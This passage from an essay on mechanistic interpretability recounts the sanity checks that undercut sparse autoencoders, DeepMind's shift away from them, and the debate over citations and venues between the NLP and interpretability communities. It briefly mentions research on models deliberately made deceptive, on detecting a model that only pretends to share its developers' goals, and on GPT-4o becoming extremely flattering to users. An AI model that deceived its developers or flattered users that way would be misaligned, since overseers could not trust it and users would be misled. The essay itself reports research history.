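Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023, and the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found that the difference between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic's team had run the right control, but on a model too small to reveal the problem.

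In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four popular kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

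The artificial task was hard. By the rule from compressed sensing, picking out 20 active features from 3,200 takes about $20\ln(3200/20)\approx 101$ dimensions, ignoring a constant factor, and the data had 100. But it was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered 3 out of 3,200 in the same setting. Looking only at how well each SAE reconstructed its input would not have revealed this difference.

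Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. One version kept the dictionary directions fixed at random values, and another let them move only a limited distance from their random starting points. A third froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. The restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's output.

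These SAEs were only partly random. With a fixed dictionary, training can still adjust when each feature becomes active, so a feature with an arbitrary direction may still have an intelligible pattern of activity. In the version with limited movement, a direction could turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn a good deal. The results mean that a good score on these tests, which SAE researchers had been using, is weak evidence that the features are real. They don't prove that ordinary SAE features are meaningless.

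### What DeepMind's team gave up

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they were deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs for the moment. They planned to move to other interpretability projects: comparing versions of a model, studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, wrongly reported that Google DeepMind had announced it was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability", though later in the article they say more accurately that DeepMind deprioritised SAEs.

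The team also planned to keep using SAEs, mainly to explore unexplained behaviour, and thought some further research on their flaws was worthwhile. But they no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and they suspected the field had invested too much in them. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, the team's list of its forum posts, has a recruitment notice for applied interpretability research immediately before the negative results. More than a year later, Nanda was still leading an interpretability team at DeepMind and repeating Anthropic's latest experiments.

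Several SAE researchers replied on X, and Sam Marks of Anthropic copied the exchange into the post's comments. Tom McGrath valued SAEs because they learn without labels, which he considered the only way to discover something new. Nanda answered that the original hopes had been much more ambitious. People had wanted a complete and crisp decomposition of a model into concepts, and he thought this should have done better at detecting harmful intent.

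Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar data, because that depends on whether classifiers that use few concepts generalise better, which is a question about classifiers rather than SAEs. If a linear probe is enough for a task, he suggested, the task may not have required interpretability. He thought researchers had chosen their tasks badly. Nanda conceded that the tasks could be much better chosen, but said he had changed his mind because of many failures, not just this one. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for them.

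A reader of the post gave another reason to doubt the test. The researchers started from a human concept of harmful intent, but an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts. If the model's concept is slightly different (the reader called it "schmarmful" intent), an SAE that found it would score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though it was more faithful to the model. The reader suggested predicting the model's later behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This is a good suggestion because the model's behaviour would show which concept was more useful.

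The two sides ended up fairly close. A reply in the comments, evidently from a co-author of the post, compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Clustering can give a useful first impression, but it often divides the data awkwardly, and a supervised method usually works better once the researcher knows what to look for. Marks was happy to call SAEs "just" a tool for fancy clustering and said he had always treated them that way. He accepted that people who had expected a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to be disappointed.

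SAEs were still popular in early 2026, when Korznikov and colleagues proposed their restricted versions as a minimum check for future work. Their paper was in the ICML 2026 programme. The claim that SAEs help people explore a model or dataset has held up reasonably well. There is much less support for the claims that SAEs uncover the model's true concepts, or that they detect or steer known concepts better than other methods.

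### Would peer review have caught the errors?

A peer-reviewed paper on the same subject had a similar weakness, which suggests that skipping peer review did not cause these failures. In 2024, ICLR published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues. The paper reported that SAE features got better automated interpretability scores than random directions and features from older unsupervised methods. The reviewers were satisfied with this evidence, but Heap and colleagues later showed that such scores can establish little. Few people in 2023, reviewers included, were asking whether an SAE could beat a linear probe.

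Saliency maps have a similar history. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and checked whether the maps changed. Some methods, including plain gradients, passed. Others produced nearly the same map for a randomized network as for a trained one, including Guided Grad-CAM, which had appeared at a leading vision conference. Researchers had published and used these maps for years because they looked convincing. Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 study as the model for their own test.

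The correction of claims about SAEs didn't depend on journals or conferences either. AxBench came from academics, and Kantamneni and colleagues published at ICML 2025, but DeepMind's post did as much as either to change opinions. The DeepMind team put it on a forum because they considered the results a poor fit for a paper. The post is rough, with placeholders where cross-references should be. A moderator featured it partly because it reported negative results. Conferences have often been reluctant to accept such results, and the team might never have published these if they had needed to turn them into a paper.

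Reviewers from NLP could still have helped. Zhang and Bowman had shown at BlackboxNLP in 2018 that classifiers can read parts of speech from a random network, a result close to Heap's seven years later. Someone who knew their paper would have asked for a random-network control at every model size. A reviewer might also have asked OpenAI's team to count the texts on which an explanation failed, or Olsson's team to limit their claim to small models. These ordinary requests would have made the articles more accurate.

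Peer reviewers would probably have missed the central problem with SAEs, which is that the method had no consistent advantage. Showing this took several teams, 113 datasets and a public collection of trained SAEs, and no reviewer does that much work. AxBench appeared about 15 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, much longer than a conference takes to review a paper.

Whether outsiders could test a result seems to have depended more on access to materials than on where it was published. Huang and colleagues could check OpenAI's explanations because OpenAI had released them and anyone could download GPT-2 XL. AxBench relied on DeepMind's SAEs. Anthropic didn't release Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders couldn't run these tests on the features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Outsiders have shown that SAEs on Gemma, Llama and Pythia fall short. It would be surprising if Claude's were very different,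 but only Anthropic can test them.

### The damage to the field's reputation

Hendrycks and Hiscott published their essay two months after DeepMind's post and cited the disappointing SAE results as evidence against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They called the returns on more than a decade of research "roughly nonexistent" and wanted funders to scale the field down. They were partly responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued in April 2025 for more interpretability research and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

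They argue from principle that any short explanation of a large model has to leave out the unusual cases, where simple rules fail and accidents are most likely. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model.

This objection is strong against attempts to explain a whole model, but weaker against attempts to answer one question about it, such as whether it is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Smith and colleagues thought an approximate understanding could be enough for that. Marks went further, arguing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. The disagreement is about whether a partial explanation will cover the cases that matter, which the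 tests so far don't settle.

Their argument from the track record is less careful. Besides SAEs, they list saliency maps, although Olah coined the word "mechanistic" to distance his work from them. They say that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network, apparently referring to Adebayo's study, but leave out that some of the methods passed. Two of their other examples are better. One is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. The other is DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, in which months of work only partly explained how the model did one task.

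Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, as a more promising approach. It looks for patterns across many neurons. In AxBench's tests, linear artificial tomography, a method from his team's paper, detected concepts about as poorly as SAE features chosen by their labels and steered slightly worse. Difference in means, which also works with whole patterns of activity, did much better at detection, so AxBench doesn't discredit the general approach. But AxBench was public when Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, and they mention only the bad results for SAEs.

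Two readers replied under the essay. One objected that representation engineering also makes a doubtful assumption, that each concept corresponds to one fixed direction everywhere in the model. The other, who signed as John, had used an SAE to study a small Llama model trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. He agreed with the essay about individual features, since 13 of the 15 he examined had almost no effect when he removed them. But when he grouped features that were active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. He took this as a sign that the mechanistic approach and Hendrycks's preferred one are less opposed than the essay suggests. His comment includes no comparison with a linear probe or a prompt.

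## Shared venues and the citation record since 2023

By the end of 2023, NLP researchers had complained publicly about missing citations, and people in both the NLP and mechanistic interpretability (MI) communities were trying to reduce the divide between them. BlackboxNLP held a panel on MI, ACL dropped a rule that had discouraged some MI researchers, and 29 people from companies, non-profits and universities wrote a long review of the field together. These efforts brought many researchers from the two communities together, but it's harder to tell whether they changed what people cite.

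### BlackboxNLP's invitation

In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, who had complained about the representation engineering paper, also publicly invited MI researchers to submit their work to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with other approaches. In a tweet that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that every main NLP conference had an interpretability track.

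ACL's 2023 *BlackboxNLP* workshop took place in Singapore on 7 December. In the proceedings, the organisers list mechanistic interpretability (MI) among the workshop's topics. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg gave one of the eight contributed talks. In the afternoon, Jing Huang's team presented its test of OpenAI's neuron explanations, and the academic Antoine Bosselut gave an invited talk, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning". The organisers also invited MI researchers to an hour-long panel on the field at the end of the day.

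Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the panel discussed the divide between the communities. MI researchers had begun submitting to general machine-learning conferences, but Nanda conceded that they were still not submitting to the specialised NLP tracks and venues with similar aims.

His own paper that morning was an exception. The workshop's programme committee included Saphra, Wiegreffe and Shauli Ravfogel, who complained that year about a post that ignored earlier work. An MI author who submitted there had a good chance of getting a reviewer who knew the older literature, which the others were missing. The workshop wasn't especially hard to get into either, since the organisers accepted 46 of the 66 submissions, counting short abstracts.

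The invitation seems to have had little effect at first. In their slides for the following year's workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that MI researchers "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP "despite outreach". They gave no attendance figures, so this is their impression as regular attendees.

### ACL's embargo on preprints

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, MI researchers were discouraged partly by ACL's policy on preprints. From 2018, ACL rejected submissions if the authors had posted the work under their own names during an "anonymity period", which began a month before the submission deadline and lasted until the decision. On ACL's 2026 calendar, it would have run from 5 December to 4 April. Authors could keep an older preprint online, but they had to declare it and could not publicise or update it during the period. ACL wanted to keep reviewers from finding out who had written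 a paper, because they might favour famous authors.

The ban on updates would have been awkward for anyone whose work had started on a forum. ACL expressly allowed only corrections to people's names. Suppose Alex Turner's group had been waiting for a decision from ACL when Dan Hendrycks asked for a fuller related work section. If ACL had counted their post as a preprint, they would have risked rejection by expanding the section to give other researchers more credit, even though the rule was meant to make review fairer.

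The rule also caused trouble within NLP, where critics thought it was hardest on early-career researchers, as Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) explain in *The Double Bind*. A PhD student looking for a job needs other researchers to see their work, but the rule prevented them from showing it under their own name for months. If another group posted something similar in that time, the student's paper would seem to have come second. Established researchers had less need to publish quickly. One graduate student told Pranav and colleagues that groups with more resources could also get round the rule by finishing and posting their papers a month before the deadline.

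Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher on the ACL committee that reviewed the policy, gave his personal view in a note he posted online in 2023 as yoavg. He doubted that fame raised review scores by much, and argued that even if it did, few other authors would be hurt. Conferences compare papers mainly within one subject area, where most are clear acceptances or rejections, so a famous author's higher score takes a place from someone else only if both papers are in the same area and close to the borderline. He called waiting for anonymous review in a fast-moving area "a failing strategy", because people submitting to machine-learning conferences, which had no such restrictions, might publish first. Interpretability of language models was surely one of those areas by 2023.

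The weak point in this argument is that the work of famous authors and the people they might push out is most likely to overlap in popular areas. Goldberg granted this, but thought that authors there had the strongest reasons to post early anyway.

In September 2023, ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* (2023) asked members whether authors should be free to post their submissions at any time and mention them on social media. ACL (2024) adopted the new policy on 12 January, starting with the 15 February deadline. Submissions must still be anonymous, and ACL asks authors not to publicise their work too widely, because it needs reviewers who don't know who wrote the submissions.

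Authors quickly took advantage of the change. Pranav and colleagues looked for preprints of about 47,000 papers from ACL venues. The share with a preprint online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. The share available to reviewers is higher, because this count leaves out preprints posted during review. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, since preprints were already becoming more common under the old rule.

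Removing the rule helped some institutions more than others. By 2025, 52% of papers from the 50 institutions that publish most in NLP had an early preprint, compared with 36% from institutions outside the top 250. Pranav and colleagues analysed 1,923 reviews of accepted papers. Reviewers who said they knew who the authors were gave papers from the top 50 institutions an average of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.21 from reviewers who didn't. The difference was not significant for other institutions. The gap for the top 50 is consistent with the bias that the rule was supposed to prevent, but well-known authors may also write better papers, and looking only at accepted papers doesn't fully rule this out. Pranav and colleagues found no evidence that the rule had protected the people it was meant for.

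These figures cover NLP as a whole, so they don't show whether more MI researchers now submit to ACL venues. MI researchers can at least post a result on a forum, correct it when readers complain, and submit it to ACL in the same month.

The change has also made it harder to know what to cite, because there are now many more new arXiv papers to keep track of. One respondent to Pranav and colleagues' survey complained that reviewers expect authors to comment on every one. ACL's rules may excuse an author who misses one.

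### Workshops at machine-learning conferences

The MI community had meanwhile started its own academic meetings. ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* took place on 27 July 2024, with the usual talks and posters. Its organisers included Nanda, the physicist Max Tegmark, Mor Geva and Kayo Yin. Geva, an academic, had co-authored work at the previous BlackboxNLP, and Yin later co-wrote the study of function vector heads. David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, gave the first talk.

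Lawrence Chan, a co-author of Redwood's causal scrubbing work, was another organiser of the workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list Atticus Geiger as an organiser. Chan and Geiger were apparently working together on it less than two years after the causal scrubbing work failed to cite Geiger's papers.

Bau and Tegmark also helped organise a New England workshop series that began the same year. In December 2024, Nanda, Geiger, Fernanda Viégas and Jacob Steinhardt spoke together at a NeurIPS workshop on interventions in large models (*Panel Discussion*, 2024). Long-standing NLP researchers often speak at MI meetings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe regard as a sign of growing unity.

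NLP researchers helped to organise MI workshops and spoke at them, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, MI researchers preferred machine-learning conferences and new workshops to BlackboxNLP. This matters for citations because a workshop's organisers choose its reviewers. An MI workshop with Geva and Geiger among its organisers is much more likely than a comment thread on the Alignment Forum to provide reviewers who know the NLP literature. But a new workshop has to recruit these reviewers, while BlackboxNLP already had a committee full of them.

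### The meeting of August 2025

In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic arranged "Interpretability: the next 5 years", a meeting of academic and industry researchers, and invited participants to contribute short papers for discussion. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who has long worked with Geiger, publicly posted his draft, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), before the meeting.

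Potts was less concerned with the divide than with people outside the field who doubt that any of its work is useful. Some think large neural networks are too complex to explain. He replied that biologists haven't given up on living things, which should be harder to understand than networks that people built and can inspect completely. Others say interpretability never improves models. Potts listed improvements he thought it had produced, including better designs inspired by induction heads and better steering from causal abstraction.

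That list puts a discovery by Anthropic next to a theory developed at Stanford, regardless of which community each came from. It also shows how differently the two communities can see the same development. One of the designs Potts credits to induction heads is H3, a model that had alarmed safety researchers in 2023 but that Potts saw as a success to show to sceptics.

The objection Potts found hardest to answer was that interpretability isn't helping with AI safety. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding any circuit. Potts still expected interpretability to help in the long run, but he advised the field to strengthen its theory, study things people care about, produce more practical improvements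 and "diversify away from AI safety".

If the field followed this last piece of advice, the communities would be less divided, because most MI researchers joined out of concern about safety. It might also cost the field money. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already warned that some generous funding could disappear if safety researchers lost interest in interpretability.

Potts's draft doesn't discuss missing citations. Perhaps he thought the matter less urgent than whether the field had a future, or perhaps it bothered him less by 2025. Potts, an academic, posted the unreviewed essay on his own web page to start a discussion, after getting comments from four colleagues who had all worked on the Stanford studies described earlier. Forum authors had been doing much the same for years. Publishing this way suits an opinion essay, which claims no new result that needs careful comparison with earlier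 ones.

### Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability

The review by Sharkey and colleagues is the best place to look for a change in citation habits. Of its 29 authors, six are from Apollo Research, nine list a university affiliation, and most of the others work at AI companies or small research organisations. Several had been on opposite sides of the disputes in earlier sections. They include Stephen Casper, who had accused safety researchers of renaming old ideas, as well as Geiger and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the causal scrubbing post. Four authors (Nanda, Wattenberg, Geiger and Geva) had work in the 2023 BlackboxNLP programme.

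Even so, the partnership was unequal. Belinkov, Ravfogel, Jacob Andreas, Saphra and Wiegreffe are not among the authors, and not every author with a university affiliation is an NLP researcher. Tegmark, for example, came from physics. The first two authors are Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai of Apollo, so the review would probably count as MI under Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule about lead authors.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, commissioned "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". In the January 2025 preprint, Sharkey and colleagues explain that Apollo combined the authors' views on the organisation's behalf, and that no individual author necessarily agrees with all of it. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which conducts its peer review on the website OpenReview, published the later version.

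Sharkey and colleagues' introduction describes three lines of interpretability research. In the first, researchers build models that are simple enough to understand from the start, such as decision trees. In the second, they study why a model made a particular decision, using methods such as saliency maps, integrated gradients and LIME. In the third, mechanistic interpretability (MI), they study how a model solves a whole class of problems. The introduction is quite generous to explainable AI (XAI), citing around 20 works from the first two lines and presenting them as answers to different questions, not as failures.

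Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability technically, as work on the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise, meaning to handle cases it wasn't trained on. Much of what NLP researchers did from 2016 fits this definition, but the introduction doesn't discuss NLP interpretability separately. Its examples of early work are feature visualisation and network dissection, both from image recognition, and it then moves to "more recent work", nearly all from 2023 or later. The recent researchers it cites include Geiger and Geva. A newcomer could read this passage without learning that anyone had studied the internals of language models before 2023.

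Saphra and Wiegreffe list six early studies of neurons in language models, published between 2017 and 2020. In the preprint's passage on individual neurons, Sharkey and colleagues cite 14 works for early attempts to interpret neurons and similar units. These include only one of the six, a 2019 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, and most are about images. Some omissions are expected, since Sharkey and colleagues say their review is about the future and direct readers to nine others. Still, if they had learned the history mainly from NLP, they would have chosen different examples.

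Other passages have better citations. When Sharkey and colleagues write that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, they credit image research from 2015 and 2016 and several studies of animal brains, as well as Olah's work. They cite NLP papers on how attention patterns can mislead. In their section on probes, they warn under separate headings that probes need carefully chosen data and that probes find correlations rather than causes. NLP researchers had learned both lessons from about 2018 onwards. Sharkey and colleagues also cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on the confusing uses of the word "mechanistic" and acknowledge that the name has partly cultural origins.

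The journal version has a fuller guide to the methods and a table summarising them, but its introduction repeats the preprint's history of the three lines almost word for word. If the journal's reviewers noticed that the history left out NLP, they didn't get it changed. Peer review doesn't guarantee a complete history either, especially at a machine-learning journal, whose reviewers may not know the ACL literature.

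### Counting citations

No published study appears to have measured how often researchers in MI, NLP interpretability and XAI cite one another. The judgement that citation habits have improved therefore rests on individual papers, such as Turner's later versions and Anthropic's 2026 article, and one could choose others that suggest the opposite.

Counting citations would also take care, because researchers cite the same work in different ways. The sparse autoencoder paper that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as Cunningham and colleagues appears in Sharkey and colleagues' review as Huben and colleagues, because the conference version lists its authors in a different order. Anthropic published both *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Toy Models of Superposition* on its Transformer Circuits Thread, but Saphra and Wiegreffe list the first as a blog post and the second as an arXiv paper. A count limited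 to conference papers and preprints would include only the second. It would also miss nearly everything on the forums, so it would understate how much academics draw on MI.

The closest thing to a measurement is Saphra and Wiegreffe's remark about popular MI guides that start in 2021 or 2022. Their three examples show that such guides exist, but not how common they are. A student who relies on one would miss the first three BlackboxNLP workshops and the 2020 papers that introduced activation patching to neural networks. Starting late is reasonable because beginners have limited time and many of the older papers studied networks that nobody uses any more, but the lessons about misleading probes apply to any network and would add only a few papers to the list. Two of the three guides feature Nanda, one as an author and the other as a podcast guest, so he could probably do more to correct this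 by recommending some earlier papers than any conference policy could.
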